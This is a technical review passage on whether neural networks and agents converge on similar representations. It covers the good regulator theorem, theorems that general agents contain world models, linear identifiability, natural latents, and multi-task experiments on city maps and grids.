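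Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) found less similarity in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*. Interatomic potentials are models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. The researchers used the best linear map to reconstruct each of four potentials' features from another's. The average error was 0.66, where 0 is perfect and 1 means the map explains nothing. This left about 44 per cent of the variance unexplained. When they fitted separate maps to small neighbourhoods, the average error was 0.37.

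Chorna and colleagues do not find these differences surprising. A model could store the energy in one feature, fill the others with unrelated aspects of the structure, and predict just as well. The two papers are compatible, since similarity can rise with accuracy while much of each model's representation remains different from the others. Imperial College London, in *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, reports strikingly consistent geometry across seven potentials after mapping them into a shared space through a set of "anchor" atomic environments. Such a mapping may leave out some of the differences that Chorna and colleagues count.

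Edamadaka and colleagues also found that models trained on the same data had more similar representations than models with the same architecture but different data, when tested on materials like those in their training sets. On molecules far outside most models' training data, models with the same architecture were more similar instead. Almost all the models performed poorly on these molecules, yet by global measures their representations were more alike than on familiar materials, because they all lacked the same chemical information.

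## What has been proved about agents that must model the same world

The co-occurrence argument applies to contrastive learners in an idealised world. Other theorems show that an agent that can adapt to enough changes, or reach enough different goals, must contain information about how its environment works. Two such agents in the same environment must therefore both contain that information. For two models that make the same predictions, further theorems give conditions under which one model's internal variables determine the other's.

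A proof that two agents both "have a world model" can leave open almost everything about how their networks encode it.

### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), published the oldest of these results in 1970. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) quotes the result's classical statement as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

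A regulator observes the state S of a system and responds with an action R. Together they determine an outcome Z = ψ(S, R). A good regulator keeps the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z P(z)\log P(z)$$

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator to reach the minimum entropy follows a fixed rule R = h(S), so it always responds to the same state with the same action.

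To see why, suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes an action with one outcome and sometimes an action with another. Always taking the action whose outcome is already more common overall would concentrate the outcomes and lower their entropy, so this regulator is not the best. The actions that a best regulator uses in a given state must therefore all have the same outcome, and the simplest such regulator uses just one of them.

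A controller can heat the flat, cool it or do nothing, and the weather can be cold, hot or mild. If only the matching action keeps the rooms at 20 degrees, the best rule assigns a different action to each kind of weather, so an observer could infer the weather from the action. But if the flat is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees in any weather when the controller does nothing, a controller that never does anything is a perfect regulator. It satisfies the theorem with a constant h, and its "model" contains no information about the weather.

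Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes only that the regulator has a deterministic policy, which they don't consider meaningful evidence of a model. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), Conant and Ashby interpreted the theorem more strongly, as showing that a minimal regulator had to be an isomorphic model, one with the same structure as the world it regulates. That paper adds that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

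A later version of the theorem gives the regulator internal states. For each internal state, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) lists the environment states that can accompany it while regulation succeeds, and treats this list as the agent's belief. The paper proves that an agent is a good regulator exactly when we can interpret it as having suitable beliefs of this kind and updating them as it goes. But we supply this interpretation, and the paper notes that a simpler model might describe the same agent better and that the model we attribute to the agent need not match the true environment. So neither version guarantees that two regulators are alike in any of the three senses.

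### Adapting to change requires a causal model

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) obtain a more substantial model by requiring more of the agent. They describe the environment as a causal network, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision and receives a utility U that depends on the decision and the environment. They assume that the decision does not affect the environment variables that matter for U, and that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities.

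An intervention changes one variable from outside, for instance by forcing a window open. A mixture carries out one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Let Σ be the set of all mixtures of interventions that act on a variable without regard to the others, and let π*_σ be the agent's policy after mixture σ. The agent knows which mixture applies. If its policy is optimal after every one of them, then for almost all environments

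$$\{\pi^*_\sigma\}_{\sigma\in\Sigma} \;\text{ determines }\; G \text{ and } P$$

where G is the diagram of arrows among all the direct and indirect causes of U, and P is their joint probability distribution.

The proof looks for the mixtures at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a robot earns a reward for guessing correctly whether a door is shut. If someone opens the window, the draught leaves the door shut with probability p, which we don't know. We tell the robot that someone opened the window with probability q, and otherwise propped the door open. The door is then shut with probability qp, so the best guess switches from "open" to "shut" when qp reaches ½. If the robot switches at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8. (If p is below ½, we use a mixture in which someone may have wedged the door shut.)

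We can then repeat the test with someone closing the window. If the probability is again 0.8, the window has no effect on the door, even if the two are correlated in everyday life. We can therefore infer both the direction and the strength of causal effects from the switching points.

The qualification "almost all" excludes finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects the spread of the utility but not its average. The agent doesn't have to be optimal. If its expected utility falls short of the best by at most δ, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ while δ is small, though the recovered model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find approximately optimal policies after such interventions.

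Two agents that pass this test must share information about causes and effects. But the test is very hard to pass because it includes interventions on variables that the agent may never observe. It also excludes the fridge robot, because the robot's moves change which room it is in and therefore its reward.

### Reaching varied goals requires transition probabilities

Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem covers agents that act step by step. It challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 idea that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal models because the world is its own best model.

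The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. A transition probability p is the chance that a particular action in one state leads to a particular next state. The agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities.

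The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the sofa and then the fridge, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. For each transition probability p, its policy then determines an estimate $\hat p$ that satisfies

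$$\lvert \hat p - p \rvert \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}\;p(1-p)}$$

The proof extracts the estimates by offering the agent bets. Suppose the door north of the southwest room sticks, so that going north succeeds with probability 0.7. The robot must try the door ten times, returning to the southwest room between attempts. It can satisfy its goal in either of two ways:

- It first moves north, and then at most k of the ten attempts succeed.
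- It first moves east, and then more than k of the ten attempts succeed.

The robot cannot influence the door, so its best choice is the more likely alternative, and its first move shows which one it chose. The probability of at most six successes is 0.35, and the probability of at most seven is 0.62. An optimal robot therefore bets on more than k successes up to k = 6 and switches at k = 7. Dividing 7 by 10 gives the estimate 0.7.

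A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place, but not by much. If it achieves each goal with at least half the best possible probability, it must still bet on the higher count at k = 5 and on the lower count at k = 8, so it first switches at 6, 7 or 8. More attempts give a finer estimate of the door's probability. With ten attempts, the goal has depth 21, and the theorem bounds the error by 0.145 for δ = 0. With a thousand attempts, the bound is about 0.014 for δ = 0 and 0.046 for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate.

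Rare events are an exception. If the door opened only once in a thousand attempts, the bound at that depth would be about 0.001, as large as the probability. Two highly capable agents could therefore disagree about whether the door ever opens.

An agent with only immediate goals escapes the theorem altogether. At n = 1 the denominator is zero and the bound is infinite. This could have been a weakness of the proof, but Richens and colleagues show that it isn't. Consider an agent that is optimal at every goal of reaching some set of states Y in a single step. It needs to know only

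$$\arg\max_a P(s_1 \in Y \mid s_0, a)$$

which is the best action, not its probability of success. Suppose all four actions from the southwest room had the same chance p of leading to the northwest room. Every choice would then be optimal whatever p was, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1. The repeated attempts remove this freedom because the robot has to weigh the door's successes against its failures, and not just one action against another.

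Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For the agents with the most data, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 as the depth setting of the test goals rose from 10 to 600. For those with the least, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because they had learned too little for deeper goals to reveal much more. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant that the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

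However, these agents were designed to learn an explicit model and plan with it. Recovering that model from their choices alone is evidence that the extraction procedure tolerates imperfect agents, but not that agents trained without a model form one. Only the theorem supports that second claim, and its conditions are hard to verify in a realistic agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes these conditions and also proves that less general agents contain enough information to compute a model.

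If two agents both meet the conditions, each one's estimates are within the bound of the true values, so the two sets of estimates differ by at most twice the bound. The agents therefore share information, but in a weaker form than probes measure. Richens and colleagues argue that the activations must encode the world model because the policy depends on them. That is true of the activations across all goals taken together, but for a single observation and goal, a hidden layer needs to contain only enough information to choose the next action, so a simple probe may not find the transition probabilities there.

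The theorem also does not imply that an agent must learn every causal fact. If a window and a door change in the same step, the transition probabilities describe how often they change together but not which one causes the other. An agent can reach every goal without knowing this, whereas Richens and Everitt's agent must know it to adapt to interventions. Adapting to changes in an environment therefore requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a fixed one.

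### Equal predictions and linear maps

None of the results so far describes the inside of a network. Identifiability theory comes closer, by working out how much of a model its predictions determine. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that assign probabilities to possible answers y, given an input x, in the form

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

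Here f(x) is the representation in the last hidden layer, which has M units, and g(y) is a list of M weights for answer y. Many image classifiers have this form. So do language models such as GPT-2, where x is the text so far and y is the next word or word fragment.

Suppose two such models, f with g and f′ with g′, make identical predictions. In the ratio of two answers' probabilities the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

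$$\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)\cdot f(x) = \big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big)\cdot f'(x)$$

Collect M such equations, and put the differences between weights into the columns of two tables L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input. If both tables are invertible, we can solve for f′:

$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad A = (L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}$$

A single invertible linear map therefore converts one representation into the other. The requirement that L and L′ be invertible is called the diversity condition, and meeting it requires at least M + 1 possible answers.

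The theorem guarantees shared information and interchangeability at the last hidden layer, but not shared geometry. In the earlier four-room example, agent C's code is agent A's with the first axis stretched by four. If C also divides the first weight of every answer by four, its dot products, and therefore its predictions, equal A's. The two codes are equivalent for linear probes and stitching, but their geometry differs.

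The diversity condition matters especially for agents. When a policy chooses among four actions, the theorem covers it only if its last hidden layer has at most three units, and layers usually have far more. If a network with two units predicts only "fridge" or "no fridge", there is one equation for two unknowns, so the network's activity can vary in one direction without changing its predictions. World models that predict one of many possible observations are more likely to meet the condition.

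Roeder and colleagues proved the result for models with exactly equal predictions, then tested whether it approximately holds for trained networks. In networks that learned to match patches of small photographs, linear similarity rose during training. It was also higher with more data and with larger hidden layers, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units. They then compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much more correlated between models than three earlier layers were. The GPT-2 finding agrees with the theory but isn't a direct test of it, because the four models have different numbers of units and don't make identical predictions.

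Two learned representations can agree with each other without either one matching the world's true variables. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) draws this distinction and aims to establish the missing connection between learned representations and the variables that produced the data.

### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that almost equal predictions do not guarantee almost linearly related representations. They measure the difference between predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log p(y|x) − log p′(y|x) when the answers follow p. For any positive divergence, however small, there are two models whose predictions differ by no more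 than that amount, yet no linear map comes close to turning one model's representations into the other's.

Their construction rearranges the answers. Suppose robots D and E both name the room they see, using two units, and place the rooms at four points on a circle:

| | D's representation | E's representation |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Southeast | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Northeast | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
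| Northwest | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Each robot's weights for a room's name point in the same direction as its code for that room and have length ρ. With ρ = 10, both robots give the correct name a probability above 99.99 per cent for every room, and the KL divergence between their output distributions is about 0.0005. But no linear map converts D's code into E's, because it would have to keep southwest and northeast opposite each other, as they are in D, and in E they are a quarter-turn apart. Mean CCA and linear CKA are both 0.5. Raising ρ brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero without changing the codes or either score.

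The two robots disagree only about answers that both rate as very unlikely. When shown the southwest room, D gives "southeast" a probability of about e⁻¹⁰, roughly 22,000 times the e⁻²⁰ that E gives it. Roeder and colleagues' proof relies on the logarithms of such ratios, but they barely affect the KL divergence because both probabilities are tiny. They have just as little effect on the usual training loss for classifiers, so two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss with very different representations.

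In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, mean CCA stayed at or below 0.001 while the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. They also found rearrangements in trained image classifiers. Two classifiers with two-unit representations had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. The mean CCA between their representations was 0.55. This demonstration is weaker than the theorem because the classifiers' predictions weren't close (their KL divergence was about 1.1). Representing ten categories with only two units may also make such rearrangements more likely than in ordinary networks.

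The guarantee does hold under a stricter measure of how much two models' predictions differ. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on the variance of differences in log probabilities, so disagreements about improbable answers also count. If this distance is at most ε, then under some further conditions the dissimilarity between suitably transformed representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units in the representation and a dissimilarity of 0 means a match. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for the two-unit image classifiers, whose distance was about 1.55, so the bound was uninformative for them.

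Larger networks may become more similar to one another on their own. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, on an artificial classification task. Wider networks had closer predictions by the stricter measure and more similar representations. This is an observation about small networks on one simple kind of problem.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent's concepts must translate into another's, whatever form the other's concepts take. Their work is part of a research programme on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that a wide variety of minds in the same world will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts because the world's structure favours those concepts.

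Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to them. Each explains them with a latent, an internal variable that the agent doesn't observe directly. Alice's is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. Each latent must account for all of the dependence between X₁ and X₂, so that they are independent once we know it. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation:

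$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The other condition is redundancy. We must be able to work out the latent from either observation alone:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. The theorem is that Alice's latent is a function of every mediating latent Bob could use if and only if hers is natural.

For the "if" part, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Alice's latent, and two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's. For the "only if" part, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is fixed. He could equally use X₂. Alice's latent can be a function of both choices only if each observation alone determines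 it.

Suppose a room is either warm or cold all day, with equal probability, and a poor thermometer is right 75 per cent of the time. X₁ is a batch of 101 morning readings, and X₂ is a batch of 101 afternoon readings. Alice's latent is the room's true temperature. Given the temperature, the errors in the two batches are independent, so mediation holds. The majority reading in either batch is wrong on fewer than one day in ten million, so redundancy almost holds as well. Bob's latent may be different, such as the entire list of morning readings, or the temperature together with the day of the week. Either one almost completely determines Alice's latent.

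Now suppose each batch contains a single reading, and the morning and afternoon readings agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Alice explains this by a hidden temperature that each reading matches 75 per cent of the time. Bob uses the morning reading as his latent and expects the afternoon reading to match it 62.5 per cent of the time. Alice and Bob make identical predictions, but Bob's latent matches Alice's only 75 per cent of the time. Redundancy fails because one reading isn't enough to determine the temperature. Alice can't fix this by choosing another latent, because all four combinations of readings can occur, so there is no fact that can be determined with certainty from either reading alone.

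Exact natural latents are rare, but the theorem also holds approximately. If each observation determines a latent to within ε bits of uncertainty, and Bob's latent mediates exactly, then Bob's latent determines the first one to within 2ε bits. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with 2,000 flips of a biased coin, split into two equal batches. Either batch determines the median result, heads or tails, to within 0.058 bits on average, so the coin's bias determines it to within about 0.12 bits.

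They expect natural latents wherever many parts of a system carry the same information and are otherwise unrelated. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable chunk reveals the temperature, and distant chunks have little else in common. Something similar happens when one part of a state changes much more slowly than the rest. If the door between the two sides of the flat is locked, the robot's room now and its room much later both reveal which side it is on. Once we know the side, knowing the earlier room doesn't help us predict the later one. The side is therefore a natural latent, but the exact room is not.

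The theorem guarantees shared information, and if both agents' latents are natural, the translation works in both directions. But the translation can be an arbitrarily complicated function, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work or that distances will be similar. The theorem is also about variables in probabilistic models, and a trained network may not contain a separate variable that meets the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited internal bandwidth will often represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the dependence between observations. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, not a theorem.

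The natural abstraction hypothesis depends on that missing step and on natural latents being common in the parts of the world that matter to agents. The theorem assumes that the agents already make the same predictions and divide what they observe into the same parts. Two robots may not meet even these conditions if they have different sensors or habitually go into different rooms.

### What it takes to fix the geometry

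Most of these theorems guarantee that the agents' representations have information in common, but not that they have the same geometry. Roeder and colleagues' result comes closest to fixing the geometry, but it still allows one network to stretch its representation and compensate in the next set of weights. The co-occurrence argument rules this out because a single network encodes both observations in each pair, so stretching the representation would change both sides of every dot product, with no separate weights to compensate.

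When the codes span the whole layer, replacing f with Af on both sides leaves every dot product unchanged only if AᵀA is the identity. A must then be a rotation or a reflection, which preserves all distances. Assumptions about how training proceeds can also rule out stretching, as in the exact solutions for linear networks covered in the discussion of learning methods.

Reward-trained agents generally have separate weights between the last hidden layer and the actions, and these weights can compensate if the layer's representation is stretched. Two robots that reach every long sequence of goals in the flat could therefore have a low CKA score without contradicting any of these theorems. But they would contradict the theorem on goals if their policies implied very different probabilities for the sticking door.

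## The view that the set of tasks decides

On the view that tasks decide what agents represent, an agent keeps the distinctions between states that its tasks require and may drop the rest. A robot that only fetches things from the fridge, for example, can ignore much about the flat it works in. Two agents in the same environment then have similar representations only as far as their tasks require the same distinctions, so similarity should grow as they take on more tasks or harder ones. The theorem on reaching goals fits this view, since an agent with only immediate goals can know far less about the flat than one with long sequences of goals.

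### Which distinctions a task requires

A state abstraction groups together states whose differences do not matter for a task. Suppose the task is to reach a fridge in the northeast room of a two-by-two grid of rooms, with a door between every two neighbouring rooms. One robot can treat the two south rooms as the same room, going north from either of them and east from the northwest room. Another robot can treat the two west rooms as the same, going east from either of them and north from the southeast room. Both robots always take a shortest route.

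Outside the fridge's room, each robot distinguishes only two kinds of room, but the two robots group the rooms differently. If each robot encodes its distinction in a single unit, the linear CKA between their representations over the three rooms is 0.25. So two agents can perform an easy task perfectly and still have different abstractions.

A robot that must predict its rewards, and not just choose well, needs finer distinctions. Bisimulation is a standard way to define them. Two states s and s′ may share a group only if

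$$r(s,a) = r(s',a) \quad\text{and}\quad P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid s',a)$$

for every action a and every group C. Here r is the expected reward, and P(C | s, a) is the probability that the next state is in group C. In an environment without chance, two states can share a group exactly when every sequence of actions earns the same rewards from both.

Suppose the flat also has a lamp that flickers at random, so that a state consists of a room and a lamp setting. A bisimulation can merge the two lamp settings in each room, because the lamp affects neither the rewards nor the robot's movements. It cannot merge the southeast room with the northwest room, because going north earns the reward from only one of them. If the robot also earned a bonus for moving while the lamp was on, the bisimulation would have to keep the two lamp settings separate, so the grouping depends on the task as well as on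 the flat.

An agent may still represent differences that it could safely ignore. Whether reward-trained agents learn to group equivalent states, such as mirror images, also depends on their learning algorithm, as described in the discussion of learning methods.

### Counting solutions on a grid

Suppose agents observe cells (x, y) in a 4 by 4 grid, with each coordinate running from 0 to 3. An agent that has to report x needs to distinguish the four columns, and one that has to report y needs to distinguish the four rows. If all cells are equally likely, knowing the column gives no information about the row, so the distinctions the two agents need have nothing in common. Linear CKA between a unit that encodes x and one that encodes y is then 0.

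An agent that reports x and y has no task in common with one that reports x + y and x − y, but both must distinguish all 16 cells. The second agent's answers add up to 2x and differ by 2y, so if it confused any two cells, it would get an answer wrong. If each agent has one unit for each quantity it reports, their codes differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a uniform scaling, and the linear CKA between them is 1.

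| The agent reports | Groups it needs | Groupings that work |
|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 50,625 |
| y | 4 | 50,625 |
| x + y | 7 | 1,500 |
| x and y | 16 | 1 |
| x + y and x − y | 16 | 1 |

The table's last column counts the ways to group the cells so that no group contains cells with different answers. An agent that reports x can keep each column of the grid whole or split it, which allows 15 groupings per column and 15⁴ = 50,625 for all four. An agent that reports both coordinates has to keep every cell separate.

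These counts illustrate the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed to explain similarities between artificial networks and brains. According to the principle, the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more alike any two of them are likely to be. If every solution to one task also solves another, then by definition the first task cannot have more solutions than the second. Whether the tasks researchers use are hard enough to leave only similar solutions is an empirical question.

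Huh and colleagues cite the principle to support the first of their three causes of similar representations, task generality, which they also call the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis. They count both next-word prediction and filling in randomly hidden parts of images as learning many tasks at once.

Extra tasks matter only if they require new distinctions. An agent that reports x, 3 − x and whether x is even has three tasks but still needs only four groups. Having fewer solutions also does not necessarily make agents with different tasks more alike. Suppose each cell had a colour and a temperature unrelated to its position. If one agent's tasks were all about position and another's all about colour and temperature, adding more such tasks would leave each agent with fewer solutions without bringing the two any closer. Agents with different tasks converge only if the tasks depend on the same underlying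 facts.

### Seven tasks about one map

Park's experiment meets this condition, because all its tasks depend on the positions of the same 5,075 cities. Each city has more than 100,000 inhabitants and a randomly assigned number as its name, so the names reveal nothing about location. Small transformers learn to complete lines of text about these cities, such as one that gives 769 as the distance between cities 0865 and 4879. They never receive the coordinates. The seven tasks are to find:

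- the distance between two cities
- the area of the triangle formed by three cities
- the angle formed by three cities
- the compass direction from one city to another, out of eight possible directions
- whether a city lies inside the region enclosed by several others
- the perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners
- whether two line segments between cities cross.

Every model had the same six-layer architecture and processed 42 million lines during training, regardless of how many tasks it covered. Park trained each single-task model from three seeds and compared the cities' representations, mostly in the fifth layer. The tasks produced the different shapes described earlier, from threads to clusters, and CKA between models trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48. Models trained on distances were the least similar to the others. CKA also varied substantially between seeds of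 the same task. Models could not learn the crossing task on its own, so Park left it out of the single-task average, but they did learn it alongside any other task.

When each model was trained on two tasks, CKA was above 0.84 for every pair of task combinations. Models trained on the same two tasks from different seeds scored at least 0.89, so changing the tasks made little more difference than changing the seed. Some combinations shared a task, which could have inflated their similarity, so Park also averaged CKA over only the pairs of models with no task in common. This average rose from one task per model to two. In layers 4 to 6 it then levelled off at about 0.85, while in layer 3 it was still rising from two tasks to three.

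This is direct evidence for the multitask hypothesis, but the grid example does not fully explain it. In the grid, agents become more alike because additional tasks require them to distinguish more cells. In Park's experiment, a linear probe could recover the coordinates almost perfectly from every single-task model except the one trained on crossing. These single-task models already had the information that the multitask models had, and multitask training mainly changed how it was arranged.

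*Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence* describes the same kind of experiment and offers a likely reason. All its models contained a linear representation of the map, but training on several tasks strengthened it until it dominated the directions of greatest variance. Linear CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions. Suppose two networks share two map directions, and each has two unrelated directions of its own. If all the directions have equal variance, linear CKA is 0.5. If the variance along the map directions triples, linear CKA rises to 0.9, even though a probe could read the map equally well in both cases.

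Each additional task in this experiment added another million distinct training lines, so the variety of the data increased along with the number of tasks. Training a single-task model on two million distinct lines would help separate the effects of task number and data variety. Park tested only one architecture and one kind of data, and describes the support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as partial. The models also learned to predict text, not to earn rewards. A later section covers navigation agents trained to find different targets.

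### New cities that stay off the map

Park next tested whether a model with a good map could add new places to it. The model had been trained on all seven tasks, and its directions of greatest variance already looked like a map of the world. Park invented Atlantis, a group of 100 cities in the Atlantic, and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 100,000 new lines about a single task, each with at least one Atlantis city. Park also mixed in some of the original data to prevent forgetting.

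Park then tested the model on all seven tasks with Atlantis cities. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the model before fine-tuning, and 1 meant that it did as well as on ordinary cities. For tasks with numerical answers, the score was logarithmic:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log(e_0/e)}{\log(e_0/e_1)}$$

where e₀ is the error on Atlantis before fine-tuning, e is the error afterwards, and e₁ is the usual error on ordinary cities. If the error fell from 1,000 to 100 and the usual error was 10, the score would be 0.5.

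Fine-tuning on angles improved performance on all the other tasks, but fine-tuning on distances taught the model to use Atlantis cities only in distance problems. In general, learning about Atlantis through one task helped more with another if models trained from scratch on each of those two tasks alone had similar representations. This is surprising, because the fine-tuned model had learned all seven tasks together and seemed to use one map for all of them.

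Park fine-tuned models on all 21 pairs of tasks. Fine-tuning on a pair should do at least as well as fine-tuning on the better of its two tasks, and Park found clear shortfalls only in pairs that included distance. In some of these, adding distance problems made the model worse than one fine-tuned on the other task alone.

To find out where the model represented the new cities, Park trained a probe for coordinates on 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger if the fine-tuning had included distances than if it had not. A model that saw Atlantis from the start of training placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location itself did not cause the errors. A wider model, with about four times as many parameters, had the same difficulty with distances.

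Park calls a task "divergent" if models trained on it alone have low CKA with models trained on the other tasks. Only the distance task fit this description, so the evidence that divergent tasks interfere with learning comes from one task. Park suggests that training on distances stores new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use, but the experiment doesn't establish why. It does show that even when a model has a shared map of familiar cities, whether it adds new cities to that map also depends on the tasks it learns them from.

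### Many yes-or-no questions at once

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) prove in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* that, under certain conditions, an agent with enough tasks must represent the underlying factors in a simple form. They build on Johnston and Fusi (2023), who found that networks trained without noise on several tasks developed "abstract" representations, in which each factor has its own direction, the directions are roughly perpendicular, and a linear probe can read each factor.

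In Vafidis and colleagues' setting, the world is a point with D coordinates. The agent receives a series of noisy measurements of the point, scrambled by a fixed function that loses no information. For each task, it must give the probability that the point lies on a given side of a line (or a flat boundary, if D is more than 2).

Suppose D is 2 and the average of the measurements so far has a typical error of 0.1 in each direction. If the agent correctly gives a probability of 84 per cent that the point is to the right of a vertical line, its best estimate must be 0.1 to the right of the line. If the probability is 98 per cent, the estimate must be about 0.2 to the right. A second probability, for a horizontal line, fixes the estimate's height. The general formula is

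$$\mu = (C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{t}}\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat Y) + b\right)$$

where μ is the estimated position, Ŷ lists the agent's probabilities, σ is the noise in one measurement and t is the number of measurements. C and b describe the directions and positions of the boundaries, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of typical errors.

The theorem has four main conditions:

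- There must be at least D tasks.
- The boundaries must between them cover every direction. Two vertical lines would reveal nothing about height.
- There must be noise, because without it every correct probability is 0 or 1, which reveals the side but not the distance.
- The agent's probabilities must be optimal. If they have independent errors that average zero, the error in the recovered position shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks.

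The grid agents gave exact answers, so their tasks constrained only which cells they kept apart. Here the agent must also represent how far the point is from each boundary, so the tasks begin to constrain the geometry. If the outputs come from a standard S-shaped function, the position is approximately a linear function of that function's inputs. Many random boundaries give every direction about equal weight, so two agents with entirely different sets of them should have almost the same geometry in these inputs, up to rotation and scale.

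The researchers also trained recurrent networks, which carry activity forward from one moment to the next, on problems with D = 2. They fitted a linear probe for position on points from three quarters of the space and tested it on the remaining quarter. Across five networks, the probe explained a median of 0.96 of the variance, compared with 0.97 for a probe fitted on all four quarters. Performance improved with more tasks. Transformers needed fewer tasks than recurrent networks to develop perpendicular directions.

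*Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* proposes that the diversity and coverage of tasks drive the convergence that Huh and colleagues describe, provided the tasks constrain the representation at the same time. Networks that switch between tasks depending on context typically do not develop disentangled representations. This matters for robots, which often pursue one goal at a time. A robot that looks for the fridge in the morning and the sofa in the evening has two tasks but may never need to locate both from the same state.

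### Why required information does not fix geometry

The main objection to explaining similar geometry by tasks is that the same information can take many forms. Three agents could all report x and y perfectly on the grid, using different codes:

| Code for a cell | Linear CKA with (x, y) |
|---|---|
| (x, y) | 1 |
| (x, x + y) | 0.80 |
| 16 units, one active for each cell | 0.37 |

All three representations distinguish every cell, and a linear probe can read both coordinates from each. There is exactly one solution here if we count solutions by which cells they group together, but infinitely many if we count them by their geometry.

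In a similar case from Park's results, the distances between cities and the perimeters of shapes contain the same information about the map, because enough perimeters determine every distance. Both determine the map except for shifts, rotations and reflections, which do not affect CKA. Yet training on distances produced threads, while training on perimeters often produced broad sheets. The difference must come from how the networks learn or compute the answers, since the two tasks require the same knowledge of the map.

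Vafidis and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem only for the values that enter the final function. In their trained networks, as in reward-trained agents, the weights before that function can compensate for a stretched hidden layer. Their experiments suggest that training often produces a simple arrangement in the hidden layer anyway, but the tasks alone do not guarantee one.

*Contravariance Theory* tries to close this gap by considering the whole network instead of just its final outputs. In one common design, each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its output bends where the sum crosses zero. Suppose a linear map converts one network's sums into another's at this layer and at the next. A linear map cannot remove a bend, so the two networks must bend in the same places. This requires their units to match one to one, apart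 from rescaling and duplicates.

The argument applies only to units in use, meaning those whose sums cross zero on the data and whose outputs affect the next layer. If a task needs at least 60 such units in a layer of 100, at least 60 per cent of the units must match. A further theorem shows that if two networks without redundant units match linearly at the final layer, their earlier layers must match too, except in rare special cases.

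This is much stronger than a guarantee of shared information, but it holds only under strict conditions. Yamins and his co-author Aran Nayebi leave open whether real networks are free enough of redundancy and whether training avoids the special cases. The theorem also applies only to networks that match at the final layer, so it doesn't explain why Park's models converged despite being trained on different tasks. Unequal scaling and duplicated units can still lower CKA, so Nayebi and Yamins propose removing these differences before comparing networks, which leaves a core geometry that does follow from the task.

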